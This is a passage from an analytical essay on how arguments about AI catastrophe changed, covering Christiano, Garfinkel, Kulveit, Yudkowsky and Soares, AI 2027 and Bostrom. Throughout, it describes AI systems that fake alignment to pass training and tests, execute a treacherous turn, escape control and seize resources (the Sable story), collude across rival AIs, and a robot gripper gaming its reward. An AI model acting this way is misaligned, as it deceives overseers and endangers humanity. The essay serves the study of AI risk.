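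Christiano expected the slow path mainly because a worse version of a technology is easier to build and so usually comes first, though he accepted that nuclear weapons were a big exception. He argued that before anyone has an AI that can do every job, somebody will have one that does most jobs with some mistakes, and companies will already be making a great deal of money from it. He did not dispute that an intelligence explosion would follow, but he disagreed with believers in a fast takeoff about what the world would look like when it happened. They imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive advantage, while he thought weaker AIs would already have radically changed the world by then.

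Economic output is an imperfect measure of what AI can do. A company might keep its best system for its own research, while hospitals and courts take years to adopt new technology. Economic growth would then take off suddenly even if the AI had improved smoothly, and the company might be far ahead of everyone else before growth increased.

### Christiano's two stories of failure

Christiano's March 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways a gradual takeoff could go wrong. He thought catastrophe would probably not come from a single malicious AI taking its creators by surprise.

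In the first scenario, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps Bob far less in working out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because he can't quickly measure the result. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to make someone richer on paper than to give them more control over real resources.

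As AI takes over more of the work, this gap widens. Companies make more and more of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and pressuring people who complain. Investors try to do good with their growing fortunes, but their advisers merely convince them that they are succeeding.

People would notice some of this, and for a while they could choose better measures or ban the worst practices. Eventually the system would become too complicated to repair without AI, and the AI repairing it would also be pursuing something easy to measure. A country that refused to go along would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper." There might never be a day when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because for some time people really would be getting richer.

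In the second story, developers train AI by trying out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. An AI that wants influence for its own sake has a good reason to score well, because it has to score well to be used. Its score may therefore be the same as that of an AI that wants what its developers want.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals give an AI a reason to do so, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to fake it. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear unless developers worked to prevent it.

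At first these systems would make themselves useful, though now and then one would fail badly. An automated company, for example, might take the money and run. If people were good at catching small failures, they might never have a medium-sized one that frightened them into funding a proper solution. Eventually people would depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if a large number failed together. The influence-seekers would then gain more by seizing control than by continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off the collapse, or it might happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that it isn't carried out.

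In this story, the AIs together must be able to overpower humanity, but no single AI has to be ahead of the others. A large group therefore holds something like Bostrom's decisive advantage. The group could act together without a secret plan, as depositors do in a bank run, when people who have never met all withdraw their money at once because each can see that the bank may fail. AIs might turn on people in the same way once each could see that people had become too weak to recover. The story could fail if some AIs expected to do better under their human owners than under rival machines, because they would then have a reason to defend people.

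Christiano said he was scared even if the world had several years to react. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something more like the familiar picture of one AI taking over, with the same basic problems arising inside a single lab.

He also explained why people could not simply change their minds later. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers, more than ten for every human alive. The AIs would then be doing almost all the work and could stop people from removing them.

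Hanson was not convinced by Christiano's essay. According to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he read it as a version of the principal-agent problem from economics. A doctor may prescribe too many pills, or a mechanic may charge for unnecessary repairs, because the customer cannot check. Hanson saw nothing in the research on this problem to suggest that a cleverer doctor or mechanic is more dangerous.

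He was right that cleverness alone does not make people worse off. Patients do well with doctors who know far more than they do, but they also rely on other doctors, professional bodies and courts to catch the bad ones. Christiano's stories are frightening because AI runs the checks as well. The stories are much less convincing if people can keep some of those checks independent, or build AIs that reliably report on each other.

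### Whether the argument had changed

By 2019, people were giving quite different reasons for working on the same problem. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski (2019) compared the new reasons with those in *Superintelligence*. He found that the book's argument treats alignment as the source of the danger, assumes a jump in capability, and concludes that catastrophe is likely.

He thought that conclusion depended on the jump for three reasons. The jump allows one system to gain a decisive advantage. It prevents people from solving alignment by trial and error, because they go straight from harmless systems to an overwhelming one. It also makes a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

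Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump but still focused on alignment. They argued that misaligned AIs spread throughout the economy would cause human values to gradually lose influence over the future. Adamczewski noted that they seemed not to have decided whether this would count as an existential catastrophe. Others had moved away from alignment too, and worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. None of these dangers depends heavily on a jump, but he thought they were rarely existential in scale. He also found the newer arguments generally less detailed, and he wanted people in the field to say which argument actually motivated them.

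Keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons for it can look suspicious. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had considered this problem a few months earlier in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. One innocent explanation was that readers had misunderstood the original authors, or that the authors had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others. The other explanations he considered would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, though he did not think any of them reflected badly on the people involved.

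The philosopher Will MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments. Sammy Martin replied in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which appeared by March 2020, that the change was smaller than it looked, and that people had confused how fast AI would improve with whether the improvement would include a jump.

Martin followed Christiano in calling growth continuous if it follows a single trend, however steep the trend becomes. For example, if each doubling of the economy takes half as long as the one before, an eight-year doubling is followed by doublings of four years, two years, and one year. This growth has no jump and passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, yet the one-year doubling starts only two years after the four-year doubling ends.

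Martin said the old argument for an intelligence explosion implies very fast growth once AI is better than people at everything. This holds even if weaker AIs have been speeding up research for years beforehand. Christiano had likewise said in an interview that people in the field roughly agreed progress would already have exploded by the time AI reached human level, but disagreed about what would happen before then. If the difficulty of the research stays the same, earlier help from weaker AIs also brings human-level AI sooner, so a "slow" takeoff can leave people with less time overall.

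A jump would still matter in practice. Some alignment plans use a trusted AI to supervise a slightly more capable one, which then supervises the next. These plans could work even during a very quick takeoff if each step were small, but a jump would make the new AI too capable for its supervisor. Readers of the essay argued about how much the distinction explains. One said that whether progress looks continuous depends on the timescale, since the step from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant in evolutionary terms.

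Martin's account is persuasive about speed, because Yudkowsky's own argument that improvements lead to further improvements works as well for a steep curve as for a jump. But MacAskill was right that the way people come to harm had also changed. In Christiano's first story, the police can hide their failures without anyone designing a better AI. That story would still be possible if the old argument were wrong about every stage of the intelligence explosion, so the story needs its own evidence.

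### Garfinkel and the brain in a box

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI who had entered the field because of *Superintelligence*, made the most detailed criticism of the old arguments from within the field. In his 2020 interview, he said they assumed that AI would do a few narrow jobs for years and have little effect on the world. Then, perhaps within a day or a month, somebody would have a machine with roughly the abilities of a human mind. Garfinkel called this machine a "brain in a box", a term he borrowed from Yudkowsky.

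Garfinkel distinguished the sudden arrival of human-level AI from the intelligence explosion that is supposed to follow. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written at length about what a human-level AI would do next, but very little about why it would appear so suddenly. As far as he could remember, nothing in *Superintelligence* directly compared a sudden arrival with a gradual one.

Garfinkel thought AI might instead take over a few more tasks each year, while individual systems slowly became more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be much better than people at most of it, and many other very capable systems would exist. His colleague Eric Drexler had argued that specialised systems might instead do most of the work, as specialised workers do in a modern economy. Garfinkel thought the most likely outcome was a mixture too strange to describe.

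Lempel asked whether one of these narrow systems might be good at programming AI and set off the explosion anyway. Garfinkel replied that research involves many different tasks. A chip company, for example, needs people to design chips, plan and build factories, and find materials. AI would probably take over those jobs a few at a time, so science would not go from human to automatic in any single year. Lempel then suggested that the explosion might begin when one AI could contribute more to progress than all the others combined. Garfinkel answered that an AI could reach that position only if a large jump had already happened.

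He described his estimates as rough. He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%. He gave at least a one in three chance that the pace of change would eventually become radically faster, and if it did, less than a 5% chance that the shift would take two years or less. He had become roughly ten times less worried about an existential accident than when he first read the book.

Garfinkel was relieved largely because gradual progress should provide warnings. He cited a robot gripper, trained in simulation, that learned to look as if it were holding an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. If training tends to produce deception, people should see many small and clumsy cases before a disastrous one. They could also test remedies on weaker systems and use AI to examine other AI. Lempel objected that a clever AI would wait until it could get away with lying. Garfinkel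 answered that with millions of systems in use, some would misjudge their chances, as children do when they lie and get caught.

This is a good reply to the idea that the first sign of trouble must also be the last. It is weaker against Christiano's second story, in which people see plenty of failures and fix each one just well enough to carry on. A warning helps only if people can identify the cause and are willing to make the sacrifices needed to fix it. Garfinkel himself cited climate change as a case where people saw the danger coming and still did too little, though he thought the world was much better off for having seen it.

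He also doubted that developers would first build a superintelligence and then look for a goal to put in it. If a company rewards a cleaning robot only for removing dust, the robot may throw out dusty valuables and rip open the sofa. No company would sell such a robot, so developers have to teach it what customers want before they have a useful product. Progress on goals and progress on ability therefore tend to come together. This is reassuring when customers can see the damage, but less so when bad behaviour looks like good work, as it does in both of Christiano's stories.

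Garfinkel did not think the newer arguments adequately replaced the old ones. He was more sympathetic to some of them, but many consisted of a couple of recent blog posts. Christiano's essay took about ten minutes to read and Hanson's criticism about five, and the debate had largely died out after a further reply from Christiano. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that if the whole case rested on such posts, he would not be comfortable asking people to give millions of dollars or change careers. He compared the old case to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, where the theorem may still be true but nobody should treat it as proved. He still wanted the field of AI safety to grow, partly to find out how large the danger was.

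### What researchers believed in 2020

A month after the interview appeared, three researchers began to measure what people in the field actually thought. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers at organisations including MIRI, FHI and Open Philanthropy, and to some who worked independently. They received 75 replies. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that the catastrophe had taken each of these forms:

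- "Superintelligence": one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- The second part of *What failure looks like*: many AIs learn to seek influence and then fail disastrously.
- The first part of *What failure looks like*: AIs pursue what is easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- War: people fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI.
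- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe in some other way.
- Any other scenario.

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The "Superintelligence" scenario, which had dominated the founding texts, was no longer ahead. The three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control had a median combined share of 50%, so misalignment was still a leading concern, but respondents disagreed about what form it would take. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they first worked in the field.

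Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. A quarter of them gave "Superintelligence" 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. For every scenario, at least one person chose 70% or higher. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as certain as about a fair die).

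The figures are probabilities given that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who gives the "Superintelligence" scenario a 12% share believes it has a 1.2% chance of happening if they put the total risk at 10%, and a 6% chance if they put it at 50%. Clarke and his colleagues pointed out that respondents may have lowered their estimates because they had come to expect some other disaster first, rather than because they doubted a fast takeoff. The researchers also regretted naming the scenario after a book that describes many other scenarios.

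*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews conducted when GPT-4 was a leading model, found that an unaligned AI takeover was still the most common story. Some interviewees rejected that story's assumptions and instead stressed instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts more widely and found that many had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, so their doubts may be weak evidence about which of these scenarios is the strongest.

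In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The five they expected to do the most severe harm over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power and false information. The list mixes causes with effects, and a dangerous capability could belong to a misaligned AI or to an obedient one that people misuse. It therefore cannot show whether support for Bostrom's scenario has grown or shrunk.

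The closest follow-up is the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Of its 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from seizing power with AI. Respondents leaned very slightly towards less effort on misaligned takeover, mostly because of those who expected advanced AI later. These answers don't show which kind of takeover they thought was more likely, since a person may want more work on a smaller danger if hardly anyone is studying it. One commenter called the exercise an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent members of the group to read before the vote.

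### Losing influence without a takeover

The fullest version of the gradual story is *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI plotting to take it. Christiano's first story depends on AIs that pursue the wrong measures, but Kulveit and his colleagues thought people might lose control even if each AI did more or less what its user asked.

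They take the point that leaders can ignore people whose work they no longer need and apply it to all of society. Companies also need customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas need people to pass them on. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, there is less pressure on the economy, governments and culture to serve most people.

Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. If nurses and lorry drivers stop work, it has to listen to them. If it instead gets that revenue from five companies that own data centres, a strike costs it very little. States that rely on oil revenue already show something of this pattern, since rulers who don't depend on their citizens' taxes often give them less say. Garfinkel had raised a simpler form of this worry in 2020, saying that people whose labour is worth little might find it harder to keep political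 representation.

The losses in one area can worsen those in another. Companies run by AI can pay for lobbying, which weakens the laws that protect human workers and owners. AI-written news and entertainment can make the change seem normal or even admirable. Those who resist the change are at a disadvantage, since a firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that does not. Kulveit and his colleagues therefore doubted that making each AI obedient to its owner would solve the problem.

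The change could take decades or happen quite fast. If AIs acting without human direction control 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while the rest grows by 10%, they will control half after about 53 years. At rates of 100% and 50%, which might occur late in one of Christiano's slow takeoffs, it would take about 16 years.

One common reply is that people would still own the companies and could ask honest, very capable AI advisers whether they were losing control and what to do about it. This is a serious objection, because nothing in the argument explains why good advisers would fail to mention the danger. The best answer is that people can know about a problem and still be unable to fix it. Every fishing crew may know that the stock is collapsing and still go out the next morning, because the others will. But good enough advisers might also help people reach and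 enforce agreements that they could not manage alone.

Another reply is that governments could tax the new wealth, share it out and reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit answered this kind of response in a February 2025 follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He complained that people often move the difficulty from one place to another. They say the state will keep the economy serving people, but when he asks what will keep the state serving people, they point to something else. He also thought it too easy to assume that future AIs would work out the answer.

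His complaint is fair once the state has stopped needing its citizens, but less fair to people who want to act early, while voters can still write protections into law. Pensioners in many countries have kept a good deal of political influence without doing paid work, mainly because they vote and the rules that protect them are hard to repeal. It is much harder to say whether such rules would hold for a century in a world where hardly anyone's work was needed.

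A third objection concerns who "humanity" refers to, since someone may still be giving the orders after most people have lost their influence, perhaps the owners of the largest AI companies or the head of a government. That would be a concentration of power, which better alignment alone would not prevent. Kulveit and his colleagues thought that even these people might eventually lose control, because competition would push them to hand over their decisions too. That last step is the least certain part of the argument, because a ruler with no serious rivals would have little reason to give up any control.

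## The founding case restated after deep learning

While Christiano, Kulveit and others rebuilt the case for catastrophe around gradual change, some people thought the original needed much less revision. Deep learning had even strengthened one part of it, since nobody can check a neural network's goals by reading its code.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published their book in September 2025. Its claim is conditional: if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The argument goes roughly like this:

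1. Intelligence is the ability to predict and steer the world, and nothing limits it to the human level.
2. Companies grow AIs rather than design them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, but not the mind that results.
3. Training on hard tasks produces systems that act as if they want things, because a system that finds a way round obstacles scores better than one that gives up.
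4. What such a system wants will not be what its trainers had in mind.
5. Keeping people alive is rarely the best way to get what it wants, so it will take the resources they need.
6. It will win any conflict, just as a chess engine beats an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves.
7. People get only one attempt. They have to develop safeguards on AIs too weak to defeat them, and those safeguards must then work on the first AI that is strong enough.

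Yudkowsky and Soares support the fourth step with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which gave humans a taste for sweetness. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from the selection pressure alone. Yudkowsky and Soares think the way a company trains an AI is just as poor a guide to what the AI will pursue once it has many more options.

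The comparison has limits. Natural selection can't look ahead, whereas developers can notice a strange preference and retrain the system, at least if the preference shows up in tests. An AI could also want odd things without killing everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calls it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans. If it cared about people even slightly, it could spare them while giving up very little. Yudkowsky and Soares think even that much concern would be an unlikely accident.

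### What the book can do without

The middle of the book tells a story about one way the disaster could happen. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes the company's control, acquires money and computers, and persuades people to work for it. Sable later releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI.

Sable gains a good deal of power before making itself vastly smarter. It waits because it has an alignment problem of its own, since a smarter successor might not share its goals. The argument doesn't depend on anything like the one-week timetable in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and an AI that needed several years to gain the upper hand would be just as deadly.

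The book's story has a single hostile AI, but its argument doesn't depend on there being only one. Several superintelligences might bargain with each other and leave people out of the deal, much as Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 2008. Nor does the argument depend on who builds the AI, since a careful company, a dictator and a democratic government would all lose control of it in the same way. The book therefore has little reason to dwell on what the AI's owners might do with it.

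The book's argument needs two assumptions: that training will give a powerful AI the wrong goals, and that people must get it right with the first AI able to defeat them. A short takeoff or a single winner would make matters worse, but the conclusion does not depend on either.

The proposed remedy has changed the most since 2008. At that time, Yudkowsky hoped that a small team would build a Friendly AI first, and he dismissed any strategy that needed everyone's cooperation as hopeless. As Bostrom describes it, Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls for a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date. In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that genetically engineered geniuses might eventually help humanity make the transition safely.

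Deep learning makes a ban somewhat easier to imagine. Inspectors could never have searched every home for a seed AI running on an ordinary computer, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. That advantage would shrink if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on less hardware, so the ban would have to cover research as well.

### Whether people get only one attempt

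The most relevant criticism of the book concerns its last step. Clara Collier argued in a review for *Asterisk* that the idea of a single attempt depends on a sudden intelligence explosion, which the authors barely defend. Like Garfinkel, she thought gradual progress would let developers learn from weaker systems first. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, defended the book, replying that its argument does not need an explosion. However slowly AI improves, he argued, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and nobody will have tested the safeguards on such a system before.

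Collier is right that the size of the steps matters. If each model is 10% more capable than the last, we should be able to learn a lot about the model just above the threshold by testing the one just below it, but we may learn very little if each is ten times as capable. Harms's point holds even when the steps are small, because a slight gain in ability may be enough to make a treacherous turn worthwhile.

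In his 2026 paper, Bostrom is more hopeful about the same period. He divides the future into the years before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, perhaps for weeks or months, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. Progress would stay fast for about another year and then slow.

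In one version of Bostrom's model, developers also test the system as they go. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass five tests in a row about 33% of the time, compared with 59% for a system with a 10% risk. He acknowledges that such tests can't reliably tell these two systems apart, though they are better at catching very dangerous ones.

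The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the most capable dangerous systems to recognise a test and pass it. If they are right, a long run of passes could be a bad sign, so the value of Bostrom's pause depends heavily on whether researchers can find out an AI's goals without relying on its behaviour.

### A company staffed by copies

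Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario keeps much more of the old emphasis on speed. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors begin three to nine months behind.

OpenBrain uses many copies of its latest model, rather than a single seed AI, as programmers and researchers to help develop the next model. The table shows how much faster the company improves its algorithms than it would with human researchers alone.

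| Date in the scenario | System | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | about 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, with 200,000 copies | about 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, with 300,000 copies | about 50 times |

In AI 2027, Agent-3 codes better than any human, yet 200,000 copies of it only quadruple the pace of progress, because coding is just one part of research and experiments need scarce computing power. Agent-4 is also better at choosing which experiments to run. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, about nine months after it automates coding. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but most legislatures would still be too slow to respond.

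Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, and by the autumn the main Chinese company, DeepCent, is about two months behind OpenBrain. At 50 times the normal speed, two months of work equals more than eight years of ordinary progress. But DeepCent is speeding up too, so it won't necessarily stay eight years behind.

The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 all run on the same network and, in the scenario, share the same goals and work together to hide them. They are therefore closer to Bostrom's single decision-making agency than to an economy of competing firms or the crowd of separate AIs that Hanson expected. The shared goals and cooperation are assumptions, since copies given different jobs and information might come to disagree.

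*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027. The public learns of evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 working because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to OpenBrain. That successor later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which people mistake for a peace treaty. The AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. The two rival AIs thus form something like a singleton by agreement rather than conquest.

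In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and OpenBrain builds models whose reasoning people can read. The President has the company take over most of its American rivals' computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to about half. The new AIs do as they are told, and the committee ends up with the most powerful technology in history. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the two outcomes as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". Here the state helps create the single winner and a few people keep control of it, whereas in the founding texts the winning AI usually escaped its makers.

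### How the forecast has held up

*AI 2027* describes a takeoff in 2027 without claiming that one would probably happen that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, though almost everyone on the team still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year. A later median is compatible with this because someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still think it as likely as not that takeoff will come after 2030.

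The authors' non-profit, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the authors now expected less of a speed-up in research before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

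In a later update, AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, companies would automate coding in mid-2027. The scenario had China's best models about six months behind in mid-2026, and the group measured a gap of about seven months. The group had wrongly expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by then, and leading American companies to be better protected against criminal hackers.

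The group also lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff. Its earlier model had let software improvements take effect immediately, whereas companies need time to train new models that use them. One forecaster also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might have missed.

The close match so far is good evidence that the authors understand how the industry is developing, but much weaker evidence that they are right about the explosion itself, because people were still doing much of the research. A member of the group, commenting on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, put the overall speed-up from the AI of the time at less than 50%, and expected a dramatic acceleration only around the point when AI can do all of the research.

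In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it would like to see. The United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Even so, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have several companies in several countries advance slowly, and Kokotajlo wants them to disclose everything except their model weights. This openness would help competitors catch up and so reduce the lead that gives OpenBrain its power in *AI 2027*.

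### Bostrom's later position

Bostrom has become less definite about speed. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, he writes that superintelligence may arrive through a series of advances and deployments across the economy, with no specific moment of launch. He uses a single launch date to keep the mathematics simple. He still takes a fast takeoff seriously. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he warns that ordinary regulation could not keep up with one, and that much would then depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions.

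Bostrom's treatment of the single winner has changed more. In *Superintelligence*, the number of winners depended mainly on the length of the takeoff and the gaps between projects. In the 2025 paper, it also depends partly on governments, which could license one company and force its rivals to merge with it or close. Bostrom does not say whether they should. He expects competition to bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is much like other technologies, but he thinks a single leader that is free to slow down may be better if misaligned superintelligence is the main danger.

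Either way, he suggests that private companies should build AGI under government rules, and that people and states worldwide should be able to buy shares in those companies. He calls this "basically the status quo" and does not claim much confidence in it. He argues mainly that the realistic alternatives would leave more people out. An American state project would exclude about 96% of the world's population, and he worries that it could lead to a coup or an extreme concentration of power.

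Bostrom compares the two ownership arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. Control could be more concentrated than ownership, because some shares may carry more votes than others. In one of his illustrations, some shares carry one vote and others, perhaps reserved for founders, carry 1,000. If 1% of the shares were of the second kind, their holders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer voting rights to be widely spread, but the plan does not guarantee it.

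In the 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400. Launching immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone were above about 97%. When he allows for safety research, the best policy in his models is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

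The result depends heavily on a philosophical assumption, since the calculation gives no weight to future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this view was right, or that it was the one he would endorse all things considered. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, still read the paper as a case for acceleration, and in *Full speed ahead* he called that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

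Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. But he also writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A company acting alone therefore could not manage the longer pauses that are sometimes optimal in his models. It would need its rivals to pause too, by agreement or because governments made them.

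The table compares these works with the four claims in the familiar story of AI catastrophe. "Dropped" means the argument no longer relies on the claim, even if its authors still think the claim may be true.

| Founding claim | Yudkowsky and Soares | *AI 2027* | Bostrom, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress will jump | Dropped | Changed: steep acceleration | Dropped |
| The takeoff will be short | Dropped | Changed: about nine months | Changed: one possibility to plan for |
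| One system will end up ahead | Dropped | Changed: one company's copies lead by months | Changed: partly a policy choice |
| That system will have the wrong goals | Kept | Kept in one ending, corrected in the other | Changed: a risk that safety work can reduce |

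## What the founding texts said about misuse and concentrated power

From 2003 onwards, the founding texts considered what people might do with an AI that obeyed them, but seldom at length. They said much less about ownership and control than Bostrom did by 2025, when he was working out who would own the shares and cast the votes in a company that built AGI. It is less clear why they gave misuse so little space, and whether their belief in a fast takeoff and a single winner was the cause.

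### Warnings about the people in charge

In his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom described two ways people might fail to give a superintelligence a benevolent goal. He first mentioned that its creators might deliberately build it to serve a select group, such as themselves or whoever paid for the work. He then mentioned that a well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing the goal, which is how the paperclip factories come about.

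He thought that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits, but that people need not argue much about the exact split. If a superintelligence made the world a thousand times richer, someone with a hundredth of an equal share would still be ten times better off than the average person today. It is more important that nobody ends up with no share, which might happen if the machine served only its makers.

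Two years later, in his paper on the singleton, Bostrom extended this fear to a single individual with a decisive technology. He thought a singleton set up in advance could prevent this, but he did not explain how people could ensure that the singleton would be a good one.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who did not work on AI, wrote most directly about tyranny. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković invited him to contribute to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume they edited, which also contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) is a sixteen-page chapter on the possibility of a lasting totalitarian world order. Previewing it at Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the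 Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, or about one chance in 20,000 each year. In a 2008 Econlib post, he also argued that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily be preparing the way for something worse.

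This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a singleton will keep the world safe. AI makes the problem worse, because both of Caplan's examples depend on a dictator dying and his successors wanting something different. An AI that kept carrying out the dead dictator's orders would remove that hope. Caplan's argument is therefore a good reason to worry about the plan in Yudkowsky's chapter of the same book, which recommends that a small team build an AI able to protect humanity from every later one.

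### Whose wishes should the AI follow?

Yudkowsky (2004) had already tried, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, to find a goal for a Friendly AI that would not simply be whatever its programmers preferred.

Yudkowsky started with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond and believes it is in box A, when it is in box B. If Fred asks for box A, a friend who knows where the diamond is doesn't help him much by giving him that box. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted the first Friendly AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

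The AI would act only where these wishes agreed. Under his provisional rules, it would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, and a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI would shut down safely.

Many of Yudkowsky's reasons for this design were political. He wanted to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind", and wrote that AI programmers are ordinary people who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to give people less reason to fight over who built the AI. He wanted humanity to be able to change its mind, so he meant the arrangement only as a first step, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace or abolish.

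To test whether the idea was fair, Yudkowsky imagined members of al-Qaeda who were brilliant enough to build a Friendly AI and honestly afraid of spoiling the future. They asked themselves what they would say to an atheist American Jew who was about to build one. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless. Their best advice would be not to trust his present opinions, and to include the whole world when working out what the AI should do. Yudkowsky decided to follow the same advice.

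This argument is attractive but works only on people who already want to be fair. Yudkowsky also imagined a man called Dennis, who says that fairness means he should own the world. Yudkowsky answered that nobody else has any reason to listen to Dennis. That answer is enough in a debate, but it would not help much if Dennis owned the leading laboratory. When Yudkowsky asked whether careful AI projects would have anything to fight about, he first set aside all the projects whose leaders just wanted to take over the world.

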